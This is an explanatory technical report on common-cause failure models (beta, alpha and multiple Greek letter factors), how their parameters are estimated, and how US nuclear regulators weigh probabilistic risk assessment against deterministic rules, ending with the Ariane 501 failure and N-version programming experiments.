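Suppose that the records for groups of three channels contain 100 failure events. In 95 of them one channel failed, in 3 two failed, and in 2 all three failed. The alpha factors are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. To turn them into probabilities for particular channels, the analyst multiplies by Q and divides by the number of combinations of that size to which a given channel belongs. Channel A belongs to two pairs, AB and AC, and to one triple. With Q = 0.001, this gives

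P(A fails alone) = 0.95 × 0.001 = 950 in a million

P(A and B fail from a shared cause) = 0.03 × 0.001 ÷ 2 = 15 in a million

P(all three fail from a shared cause) = 0.02 × 0.001 = 20 in a million

These formulas apply when crews test the components at staggered times. There is a different version for plants that test a whole group together.

How much the extra detail matters depends on how many channels the plant needs. Designers often require two of three channels to agree before a shutdown, so one faulty sensor cannot stop the plant. Such a system fails if any two channels fail. The table compares the models, with β set to 5 percent so that each channel has the same total share of common-cause failures.

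| Channels needed | Failures per million demands if independent | Beta-factor model | Alpha-factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.001 | 50 | 20 |
| Two of three | 3 | 53 | 68 |

For a three-channel system that needs only one working channel, the beta-factor model is too pessimistic, because many shared failures leave one channel working. The model is too optimistic if the plant needs two channels, because a shared failure of any of the three possible pairs then defeats the system.

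The multiple Greek letter model describes the same events with conditional probabilities. β is the probability that a component's failure is shared with at least one other component, and γ is the probability that a shared failure involves at least three components. Larger groups need more letters. In the example, β is 0.05 and γ is 0.4, since 0.02 of the 0.05 comes from triple failures. These values give the same probabilities as the alpha factors, but the alpha factors are easier to estimate because an analyst can calculate them directly from event counts.

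Both models usually treat the components as interchangeable. As Rausand explains, this symmetry assumption means that every combination of the same number of failed components has the same probability. It also means that removing one component does not change the failure probabilities of the others. The assumption suits three identical pumps in one room better than two pumps in one room and a third elsewhere.

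### Where the parameters come from

Karl Fleming introduced the beta factor in 1974 for nuclear plants. *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) recounts Fleming's original example of two emergency diesel generators. US operating records gave a β of 0.133. With a total failure rate of 1 per 1,000 hours, both generators would fail together from a shared cause about 1.3 times in 10,000 hours.

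The nuclear industry has since built large databases of such events. Idaho National Laboratory maintains one for the NRC, and an international project with nine participating countries has collected events since 1994. Analysts have to decide from plant reports whether several failures had a common cause and came close enough together to matter. The failures need not be simultaneous. For example, rising humidity can disable several gas detectors weeks apart, and the plant loses its protection if the first is still broken when the last fails. In the US database, each shared event has a timing weight of 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0, depending on when the failures were discovered and how long the equipment would have to work in an accident.

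Few events are recorded for any particular component, so analysts use Bayesian estimation. They start from a prior, an estimate based on a broader class of equipment, and adjust it with the component's own events. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a US estimate for α₂ of 0.0107 for pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start. The choice of prior matters. When the laboratory calculated separate priors for different types of equipment, those for pumps and generators were 40 to 70 percent below the general prior, while those for strainers, which filter debris from water, were two to three times the general prior.

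US plants have also been reporting fewer common-cause failures. The database contains 164 for the five years from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 for the four years from 2017 to 2020. Complete losses of a redundant group fell from 25 to 2. Ma and colleagues warn that having so few events will make future estimates more difficult and may require a new method.

Most industries have no such database. Part 6 of IEC 61508 therefore offers a checklist of 37 questions in eight groups, which cover physical separation, diversity, complexity, analysis of past failures, procedures, training, environmental control and environmental testing. Each "yes" earns points that experts set by judgement. For example, putting the logic units of two channels on separate circuit boards earns 4 points, and housing them in separate cabinets earns 3. The analyst adds up the points and reads β from a table, which gives values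 between 0.5 and 5 percent for logic units and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and valves.

The checklist gives points for sensible precautions, but the points are not based on counts of failures. The checklist is also coarse. Hauge and colleagues note that a designer usually has to improve several answers before β changes, so better separation between two channels alone may leave β unchanged.

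Hauge and colleagues also compared assumed values with experience by reviewing about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations for dangerous latent failures. They counted failures as shared only if the failures were discovered at the same time or in the same test. They proposed beta factors of 11 to 20 percent, compared with 5 to 7 percent in the industry's 2013 handbook. All of the proposed values exceed the checklist's maximum for sensors and valves.

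These figures involve judgement too. Of the 279 hidden failures of shutdown valves, 68 (24 percent) belonged to shared events, yet Hauge and colleagues proposed a β of 12 percent. One reason for the lower value is that some valves that failed together served different safety functions, so their joint failure did not defeat any one function. The results also varied greatly between installations, and some installations had no shared failures in certain equipment groups.

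Govardhan Rao's thesis on the railway industry began with the opposite complaint about the checklist. The train manufacturer Alstom was concerned that the checklist's values were too high and forced it to add safety measures the risk did not justify. But Alstom uses the checklist because it lacks the failure records needed to measure the value, so its complaint is weaker evidence than the oil and gas study. Govardhan Rao's review of past railway events suggests a different problem, which is that the checklist concentrates on design while most of the shared failures came from operations.

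The next table applies some of these values to two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands. The estimate for pumps is an alpha factor, which replaces β in the two-channel formula.

| Basis | Shared fraction | Joint failures per million demands | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist minimum, logic units | 0.5% | 6 | Hauge and colleagues |
| US nuclear pumps failing to start | 1.07% | 12 | Ma and colleagues |
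| Checklist maximum, sensors and valves | 10% | 101 | Hauge and colleagues |
| Offshore shutdown valves | 12% | 121 | Hauge and colleagues |
| Early diesel generator estimate | 13.3% | 134 | Govardhan Rao |
| Offshore fire dampers | 20% | 201 | Hauge and colleagues |

The highest result is more than thirty times the lowest. The spread reflects both real differences between equipment and differences in how people define and count shared failures. All six results are well above the estimate of 1 in a million that assumes independent failures, so including a rough value of β is better than leaving it out.

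### Parameters tied to causes

An alpha factor pools failures with very different causes, which has led to disputes when the NRC assesses a real failure. In one case, an emergency diesel generator failed to start in its monthly test because paint had bound parts of the fuel linkage. The NRC treats such a failure as potentially shared, because the plant had not properly followed its procedures for checking equipment after maintenance, and those procedures applied to both generators. One could argue that the failure was independent, since nobody had recently painted the other generator, but on a different schedule workers might have painted both. A successful test of the second generator does not change the assessment, because it does not show that the generator would have worked in every other situation.

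Plant operators have objected that the calculation then uses an alpha factor that pools every kind of cause, including causes unrelated to the event. The NRC acknowledges that the pooled value can be too high or too low for a specific case. The alternative, assuming no increase in the chance of a joint failure, would understate the risk.

O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, proposed dividing the events by cause. In their invented data for pumps, installation errors cause 15 percent of failure events, maintenance errors 35 percent and the environment 50 percent. The fractions of these events that disable two pumps are 0.7, 3 and 5.7 percent. For two pumps that have all three influences in common, the overall fraction is the weighted average:

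0.15 × 0.007 + 0.35 × 0.03 + 0.50 × 0.057 ≈ 0.04

For two pumps that share a maintenance team and a room but have different installation procedures, the analyst omits the first term, and the fraction falls only to 3.9 percent. If the pumps share only the installation procedure, the analyst keeps just the first term, and the fraction is 0.1 percent. Separating the maintenance team and room therefore reduces the fraction far more than using different installation procedures.

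The same example includes two generators that power three pumps, any one of which can cool the plant. One generator powers one pump and the other powers the other two. Each generator fails with probability 0.006 and each pump with probability 0.002. If all failures were independent, the cooling system would fail about 48 times in a million demands. O'Connor and Mosleh obtain 167 in a million. Shared failures of both generators account for 120 of those, even though only 2 percent of generator failures are shared. This cut set contributes more than all the others combined because it requires only one event.

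Idaho National Laboratory has since applied the same principle to US plants, estimating causal alpha factors for five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other. The alpha factor for a cause is the fraction of its events that disabled k components. For the motor-driven pumps with an overall α₂ of 0.0107, the value is 0.0152 for design, 0.0347 for the environment and 0.0194 for human error. All three exceed the overall value because it also includes component and other causes, for which shared failures are rarer. If an investigation traces a pump failure to the environment, the estimated chance that a second pump would have failed too is about three times the overall value.

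Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, question whether the data can support this much detail. Wishart works for the research institute EPRI, and Kiper and Beckton work for the reactor supplier Westinghouse. One difficulty is that the database permits only one cause per failure. In one example, a pump failed after humidity from a steam leak reached its controls through a cabinet that maintenance staff had not sealed properly. An analyst could reasonably blame the environment or human error, and the choice determines which alpha factor the event affects. They also found cases in which the database listed one cause for a shared event and another for the individual failures within it.

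The "unknown" category shows how coding can distort the results. It contains 2 shared events and about 438 independent failures, so failures without a known cause seem almost never to be shared. Wishart and colleagues suspect that the recording process is responsible. Analysts may investigate shared failures more thoroughly and so be more likely to find their causes.

Extrapolating between groups of different sizes is also difficult. If a shared cause disabled both generators at a two-generator plant, an analyst applying the event to a four-generator plant must judge whether it would have disabled two, three or all four. The fewer real events there are, the more the estimate depends on such judgements and on the prior.

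Dividing scarce data by component, failure mode, system and cause leaves some categories nearly empty. Wishart and colleagues measure the resulting uncertainty with error factors. An error factor of 20 means that the upper end of the plausible range is about 20 times the median and the lower end about a twentieth. Roughly a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, and 5 percent are above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues recommend removing every estimate with an error factor above 20 from the published data. Where an analyst still needs a value, they recommend another method, such as expert judgement.

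Wishart and colleagues also argue that some events do not belong in these statistics. For failures from extreme environmental stress, α₂ is 0.219, about ten times the average. The same stress often causes both the accident and the failures. For example, debris that clogs a plant's water intake can force a shutdown and also disable the pumps needed afterwards. A pooled alpha factor spreads these failures over all accidents, including those without debris. Wishart and colleagues would instead put them in the event tree, as consequences of the clogged intake.

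Ma and colleagues, who include NRC staff and researchers from Idaho National Laboratory, agree that causal factors are not yet the best choice. They note that the five groups are often a poor match for the deficiencies inspectors find, and that the estimates mix dissimilar components. For now they prefer alpha factors that vary by component type but not by cause.

### The need for comparable failures

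All these models estimate future joint failures from a ratio observed in the past. O'Connor and Mosleh state the assumption that the ratio of shared failures to all failures must be the same in the system under analysis as in the recorded equipment. This is plausible for a new pump that resembles hundreds of older ones and receives similar maintenance. It is harder to defend for a novel design, because the ratio depends on what the components share as well as how often each one fails.

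*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta factor to shared software failures in digital control systems, emphasizing characteristics specific to software. Ma and colleagues distinguish failures of redundant software from cases where one digital controller disables several pieces of equipment. Analysts can show the dependence in the second case in the fault tree, without a beta factor, but for redundant programs they still need to estimate how often the programs fail together. They need the same kind of estimate for two learned controllers, and they cannot get it from the failure records of pumps and valves.

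## Which approach should decide when the two disagree?

Suppose a plant replaces the logic units in both of its shutdown channels with computers that run the same program. An analyst estimates that the program fails on one demand in 100,000 and concludes that the plant needs no other means of shutdown. A reviewer who follows a deterministic rule assumes that both copies fail and asks what would then stop the plant. US nuclear regulators have debated such disagreements since the 1970s. Their current policy on digital controls combines the two approaches. The plant's owner must assume the failure but may use PRA to show that it would add little risk.

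### The case for rules

Rules don't depend on failure rates that nobody can measure. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands would take about 300,000 realistic demands without a failure, and a reactor may need its emergency systems only a few times in its life. Supporters of PRA can rightly point out that every list of credible failures also rests on judgements about frequency. Nourbakhsh's *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* notes that "credible" has in the past meant more frequent than about once in a million years. But a regulator makes such a judgement once, in public, for many plants, while a single plant's PRA contains hundreds of estimates, and the plant's owner often saves money if they are low.

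Rules are also harder to argue away than probability estimates. In the two-channel shutdown system, lowering the beta factor from 5 to 2 percent reduces the probability of joint failure from 51 to 21 in a million, and few analysts have the data to show which value is right. A PRA documents its assumptions so that reviewers can challenge them, but a challenge also needs evidence, and where evidence is scarce the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Applicants can sometimes argue their way around a rule too. Boeing satisfied the ban on single-failure catastrophes by classifying the MCAS hazard as less than catastrophic.

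Requiring several independent layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth, also gives some protection against causes that nobody has thought of. A PRA adds up only the accident sequences that analysts have identified, and Nourbakhsh points out that it cannot yet explicitly model some known influences, such as how well an organisation performs. But a designer can always add another layer, so it is hard to know when to stop. In 1999, the NRC's advisory committee supported defence in depth where analyses are poor or very uncertain, but wanted limits on its use that reflect how uncertain the risk estimates are.

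### The case for PRA

PRA can find combinations of failures that a short list leaves out. In *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards named several that redundancy alone may not prevent: common-cause failures, multiple independent failures, failures of support systems, damage to equipment that shares a location, and repeated human errors. Regulators can write a new rule for each weakness, as the NRC did for station blackout, but they have to find the weakness first. The committee credited both operating experience and risk analysis with exposing gaps in the single failure criterion.

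PRA also shows which precautions achieve little. NRC staff used models of US plants to see how reducing the redundancy of different systems changed the frequency of core damage. The effects varied by two orders of magnitude, from a sharp rise to almost no change. A rule that requires the same redundancy everywhere can therefore divert money from equipment that matters more.

These comparisons use the same doubtful estimates as any other PRA result, but some errors cancel out. If pipes break twice as often as assumed, the risk from broken pipes is twice the estimate for both designs, and the safer design is still safer. Errors about dependence are more troublesome. For example, an analyst who wrongly assumes independence may recommend a third identical channel that adds almost no protection.

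In *Assessment of Technical Feasibility of Risk-Informed Approaches and Gaps*, a review for the NRC, Azarm and Khericha (2020) found that civil aviation, chemicals, rail and NASA also use PRA to complement deterministic analysis, not to replace it. The FAA's 2024 rule on latent failures combines the two as well. Calling PRA a complement doesn't settle what to do when its result differs from the deterministic rule's.

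### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full PRA of nuclear power plants, the Reactor Safety Study, is a good test of both cases. A team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen completed it for the NRC in October 1975. The study analysed two US reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Its executive summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

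Rasmussen's team had few data on common-cause failures. Where it lacked better evidence, it took the geometric mean of two extremes, complete independence and complete dependence. For two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, the extremes are 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, which gives

√(1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 32 in a million

The result is plausible and close to the 51 in a million given by a beta factor of 5 percent, but it comes from a mathematical convention and contains no information about what the channels share.

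In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the NRC on the study. The group approved of event trees and fault trees and recommended that the agency use them more widely, but it found the study's treatment of common-cause failure inadequate. The group could not tell whether the estimated frequency of core melt was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

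The study's ranking of accidents was more useful than its estimate of total risk. Regulators had concentrated on a break in the largest pipe, but the study found that small leaks, ordinary plant disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk. Lewis's group complained that neither research nor regulation reflected this finding. Two months after the NRC's statement, a stuck relief valve at Three Mile Island caused a small leak, and operators made it worse by reducing the flow of emergency cooling water. The study had not analysed a reactor of that make, so it did not predict the accident in detail, but it had identified the kind of accident that regulators had neglected.

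### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off all external power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The emergency diesel generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami roughly 14 to 15 metres high reached the plant, where the ground around Units 1 to 4 was only 10 metres above sea level. Afterwards only one of the plant's 13 generators, an air-cooled one at Unit 6, could still supply power. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

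The plant had both redundancy and some diversity. Most generators needed seawater for cooling, but Units 2 and 4 each had an air-cooled one in a separate building. Both stayed dry, but the flood reached the switchgear that connected them to the plant. Once the earthquake had cut the external lines, the flood alone was enough to cause the loss of AC power at Units 1 to 4, which makes it a single-event minimal cut set in a fault tree.

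The deterministic rules failed here because they did not cover a large enough tsunami or a long enough loss of power. The operator, TEPCO, had assessed the site for a tsunami of about 6 metres. Under Japan's design guide, applicants did not need to consider a prolonged loss of all AC power, because they could expect the power lines or the emergency supply to be repaired. The rules also did not force regulators or TEPCO to act on what they knew about the risk. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission reported in 2012 that both had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power.

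PRA did no better as practised at the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report on the accident found that the plant's probabilistic assessments had not addressed internal flooding and had been optimistic about what operators could do in an accident. A wider PRA might have exposed the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses external power once in ten years and that each of its two generators fails once in 100 demands. Independent failures would leave it without power

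1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 per year

If a flood that disables both generators and the external supply occurs once in 1,000 years, it contributes 100 times as much. But this result depends almost entirely on the flood frequency, which analysts have to infer from a short historical record. If they had estimated one flood in a million years, the same calculation would have led them to ignore it.

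A rule can remove the need for that estimate by specifying the outcome instead of the cause. A designer who has to assume that all AC power is lost, for whatever reason, needs a way to cool the core without it. The United States had such a rule for station blackout before the Fukushima Daiichi accident, but it required plants to cope for only a limited number of hours, based partly on how soon power was likely to return. Fukushima Daiichi went without external power for more than a week. In 2019 the NRC adopted a broader rule that requires plants to plan for an extreme natural event that removes all AC power and normal access to cooling water.

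In 2011, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) task force concluded that defence in depth should remain the main organising principle, supported by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). It also called for explicit requirements for accidents beyond the design basis, which is the set of events that a plant's designers must fully provide for. A second task force, led by commissioner George Apostolakis, proposed a separate regulatory category for such accidents. NRC staff later drafted a similar proposal for a "design-basis extension" category, which the commissioners rejected in 2014.

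Nourbakhsh, who works for the advisory committee but was writing in a personal capacity, suggests choosing the approach according to how uncertain the analysis is and how much is at stake. Quantitative assessment should guide the decision when both are low, but he prefers defence in depth when both are high. This is a sensible way to settle disagreements because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a precaution based on an uncertain number. It also lets designers use PRA to add precautions, since finding a dangerous combination does not require an accurate estimate of its frequency.

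### Attempts to replace the single-failure criterion

The NRC considered a more general answer in its staff paper SECY-05-0138, *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion* (2005). The paper followed a 2003 request from the commissioners about emergency core cooling, but the staff examined the criterion's role across the whole plant. The draft that the advisory committee reviewed in June 2005 set out a baseline and three alternatives.

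The baseline was to keep the criterion and change particular requirements as problems arose. Alternative 1 would have used the frequency of accident sequences to choose which failures designers must assume. Regulators could have added or removed sequences, but the plant's owner would have had to show that the combined frequency of the removed sequences was low. That condition matters because 1,000 sequences that each occur once in 100 million years add up to one accident every 100,000 years.

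Alternative 2 would have relaxed redundancy requirements for safety-related equipment that contributes little to safety. Alternative 3 would have replaced a fixed amount of redundancy with reliability targets. The more often plants needed a function, the more redundancy and diversity it would require. Owners would choose a target for each function and use the PRA to show that the plant as a whole met its limits on core damage and large releases.

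The committee noted that someone would have to define what it means to violate a reliability target. An inspector can see that a plant has one generator instead of two, but can't see whether a generator fails, on average, once or twice in 100 starts. A generator that just meets a target of one failure in 100 starts still has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least twice in 100 tests. Treating two failures as a violation would therefore often penalise good equipment, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave poor equipment in service for years.

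The NRC staff recommended none of the alternatives. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed that a choice would be premature and wanted to hear from industry and others whether the benefits would justify the work. In their decision on the staff's paper, issued on 21 September 2005, the commissioners had the work folded into a plan for a new set of reactor regulations, Part 53, which the agency described in *Approaches to Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2006). The new rules would be an optional alternative to the existing ones, and in the near term the agency would concentrate on rule changes already under way. One of these was the proposed rule on pipe breaks, *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005), which existing plants could choose to follow.

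The NRC deferred the Part 53 work in 2007, so the single-failure criterion stayed in force for conventional reactors. The idea behind Alternative 3 survived in a method the NRC endorsed in 2020 for reactors that use coolants other than ordinary water. Under that method, designers derive reliability targets from a PRA instead of applying the criterion.

### The policy on digital common-cause failure

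Digital controls forced the NRC to deal with common-cause failures, which the single-failure criterion leaves out in practice. The commission approved a four-point policy for new reactor designs in 1993 and expanded it in 2023 through SRM-SECY-22-0076. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* gives the new wording.

| Point | 1993 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
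| 1. Assessment | Assess whether the design has enough defence in depth and diversity | The same, with effort in proportion to the risk significance of the digital system |
| 2. Method | Analyse each postulated common-cause failure with realistic ("best-estimate") assumptions | Use realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach, or both |
| 3. Response | If the failure could disable a safety function, provide a diverse means of protection | Show that the failure is reasonably prevented, mitigated or not risk significant; otherwise provide a diverse means |
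| 4. Operators | Provide independent and diverse displays and manual controls in the control room | The same for the most important safety functions, or another approach that is comparably safe |

The 1993 policy was already a compromise. It classed these failures as beyond the design basis, meaning that regulators judged them possible but too unlikely to consider fully in design. Yet the NRC also holds that traditional analysis cannot predict how likely they are. The policy therefore required plants to survive the failure but let analysts assume typical starting conditions, such as normal power and temperature, instead of the worst ones. According to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the commissioners also softened the staff's proposal by accepting detailed demands, such as hardwired controls, only as general guidance for case-by-case decisions.

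The main change in 2023 was that a plant could use PRA to justify having no diverse automatic backup. The commissioners also added options to combine both methods and to propose a different approach to the fourth point. They gave the staff a year to write the guidance, according to the NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development* (2023). The resulting guidance, Revision 9 of the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), tells the agency's reviewers how to apply the policy.

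### The decision path

A reviewer first considers what the digital system does. A system that shuts down the reactor always needs a detailed assessment. The control room chiller is less critical, because staff have other ways to control the temperature and can shut down the plant. A simple failure analysis may be enough for the least important systems, as long as they are not connected to anything more important.

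An applicant may then try to eliminate the common-cause failure from further consideration. One way is to build different technologies or algorithms into the system itself. Each version must be able to perform the safety function alone. The versions must not share resources, such as memory or power supplies, whose failure would be unsafe, or engineering tools whose failure could affect them all. The experiments in the next section address whether separately written programs fail independently.

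Testing can also eliminate the failure, but only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every logic path that the program can execute. This is feasible only for simple equipment, since even a device with 20 on-off inputs has about a million input combinations before considering their order. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible values, so no learned controller that works from camera images could be tested this exhaustively.

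If the failure remains, the applicant chooses between a deterministic and a risk-informed path, or combines them. On the deterministic path, the analyst assumes that the digital system fails during each accident in the plant's safety report, and must show that other equipment or the operators can handle the accident. Alternatively, the applicant may accept the failure if its consequences are mild enough. For disturbances expected during the plant's operation, the dose from any radiation release must not exceed 10 percent of the guideline dose, and the reactor's cooling circuit must stay intact. For rarer accidents, the limit is the full guideline dose, and the containment must hold.

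On the risk-informed path, the analyst normally sets the probability of the common-cause failure to 1 and calculates how much this raises the plant's risk compared with a model in which the failure never happens. The failure is not risk significant if it adds less than one core-damage accident per million years and less than one large early release of radiation per 10 million years.

Suppose that a digital system starts the emergency cooling, and that an accident requiring it occurs once in 1,000 years. A separate system can also cool the core, but fails once in 100 demands. With the digital system assumed to fail, the added frequency of core damage is

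1/1,000 × 1 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 per year

This is ten times the limit, so the failure is risk significant. If the separate system failed once in 2,000 demands, the result would be 1 in 2 million per year. That would be acceptable as long as fewer than one in five of those accidents led to a large early release.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, objected to building such pessimism into the acceptance criteria. It argued that assuming a probability of 1, on top of the cautious assumptions already common in fire analyses, could distort the results. It asked the NRC to accept justified best estimates instead. The NRC refused because there is too little experience to quantify digital common-cause failures with confidence. Reviewers may accept a cautious value below 1 if the applicant justifies it, and the agency did not rule out best estimates if better evidence appears. Azarm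 and Khericha had also found that data were limited, and recommended checking a design against the requirements for defence in depth and diversity before building a probability model of its common-cause failures.

The example supports the NRC's position. If an analyst could claim that the digital system fails from a common cause once in 10,000 demands, the first design's result would drop from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per year. The design would pass by a factor of 1,000 solely because of a number nobody had measured. With the probability set to 1, the plant can reach the same result only through equipment that still works after the digital system fails.

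The failure rate used for the separate system must be its rate when the digital system has already failed. If operators have to start the separate system by hand and the failed computers also drive their displays, an estimate of one failure in 100 may be too optimistic. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to limit the analysis to operator actions that compensate for the digital failure, but the NRC insisted on including every operator action that the failure affects.

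A common-cause failure can also make equipment act when it should not. The NRC warns that partial action can be worse than none. If only part of the emergency cooling system starts but the display shows that all of it has, operators may take longer to find the problem than after a total failure. The analyst treats unwanted action as the start of an accident and does not assume another accident at the same time.

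If a failure is risk significant, the applicant has two options left. One is to show that measures other than diversity are adequate, with stronger evidence for failures that add more risk. One such measure is a watchdog timer, which puts equipment into a safe state when the computer stops responding. The timer must not depend on the computer's software, and it addresses only some failures, since a program can respond on time with the wrong answer. The other option is to provide a diverse means of protection, which may perform a different function from the one lost. It can be an existing system, a new one or, if there is enough time, an operator's action. It need not meet the full standards for safety equipment, but it must be reliable enough for the task and unlikely to fail from the same cause.

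### What neither path removes

A plant that takes the risk-informed path must still meet the rest of the regulations. Its protection systems must tolerate single random failures, and its designers must separate protection from ordinary control and use diversity as far as practical. The risk-informed path also requires adequate safety margins and defence in depth, so a low calculated risk is not enough. Even a failure that is not risk significant calls for standard design, verification and validation.

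Both paths also keep the fourth point of the policy. Operators need displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, and these must not be vulnerable to the same failure as the digital system. The controls should connect downstream of the computer, because a manual switch that sends its signal through a failed computer would be useless. The applicant may propose an alternative if the plant would be comparably safe. Under the guidance, this requirement applies only when a detailed assessment is necessary, so an applicant who has eliminated the failure at an earlier stage does not have to meet it under this policy.

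The guidance is not law, and applicants may propose other ways to comply with the regulations. It may also change soon. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which instructed the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale by November 2026. The order did not amend the single-failure criterion or the digital policy, but it is broad enough to cover both. A designer who plans to rely on the 2024 thresholds should check them against the revised rules.

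## Why do separately written programs fail on the same inputs?

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost on 4 June 1996 after a numeric overflow in the software that ran on both of its inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and movement. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the overflow to the conversion of a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster early in its flight, so the value became too large. The active unit stopped one 72-millisecond data cycle after the backup and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket veered sideways and broke up.

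The calculation that failed aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had once needed a quick restart after late holds in the countdown. Engineers had found seven variables at risk of this kind of error but protected only four, partly to limit the processor's workload. They believed the other three, including the one that failed, were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The specification also required the processor to shut down after any such error, a response that suits random hardware faults. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists corrections including switching off the alignment function after lift-off and no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault.

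Even if another team had written the backup's program as a precaution, that team would also have lacked Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification. The second team might still have chosen a larger integer or stopped the alignment at lift-off.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of a program to the same specification. The system runs all the versions on the same inputs and uses the majority output. Calculations of the benefit usually assumed that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

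Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure if a version crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

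The individual versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 7 in 10,000 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed together.

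Pairs differ greatly from one another, which the average does not show. The table lists four pairs, each with one version from Virginia and one from California. The expected number is the product of the two versions' failure counts divided by a million.

| Pair of versions | Failures of each | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
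| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

Version 20 failed every time version 8 did, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8. Versions 6 and 22 failed almost independently. A designer could not have used the 200 acceptance tests to tell these pairs apart, since most versions would pass every test.

Many of the shared mistakes concerned geometry or arithmetic. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of their versions failed 231 times, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers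 round numbers.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may catch individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to a UCLA study of six versions, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

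*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues against counting identical faults, because two different faults, even in unrelated parts of two programs, can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested whether the programs failed independently. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less freedom to differ. Testing after acceptance found five more faults, two of which were identical. This fits the suggestion that shared faults survive testing, but five faults are too few to show it.

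A later NASA-led study is better evidence in this dispute because it used a development method close to UCLA's and included one of the critics, John Kelly. The team ran 20 versions from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. The objection about casual programming is therefore weak. The objection about scale is stronger, because these university experiments used small programs written by students. Knight and Leveson limited their own conclusion to the program they tested.

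Diversity still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A majority vote among three versions failed on about 4 in 100,000 inputs on average, roughly 18 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1 in a million.

### How independent teams produce dependent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how teams that never communicate can still write programs that fail together. Different teams might write many different programs for the same specification. Let θ(x) be the fraction of all these possible programs that fail on input x. This fraction measures how difficult the input is and equals the chance that a randomly developed program fails on it.

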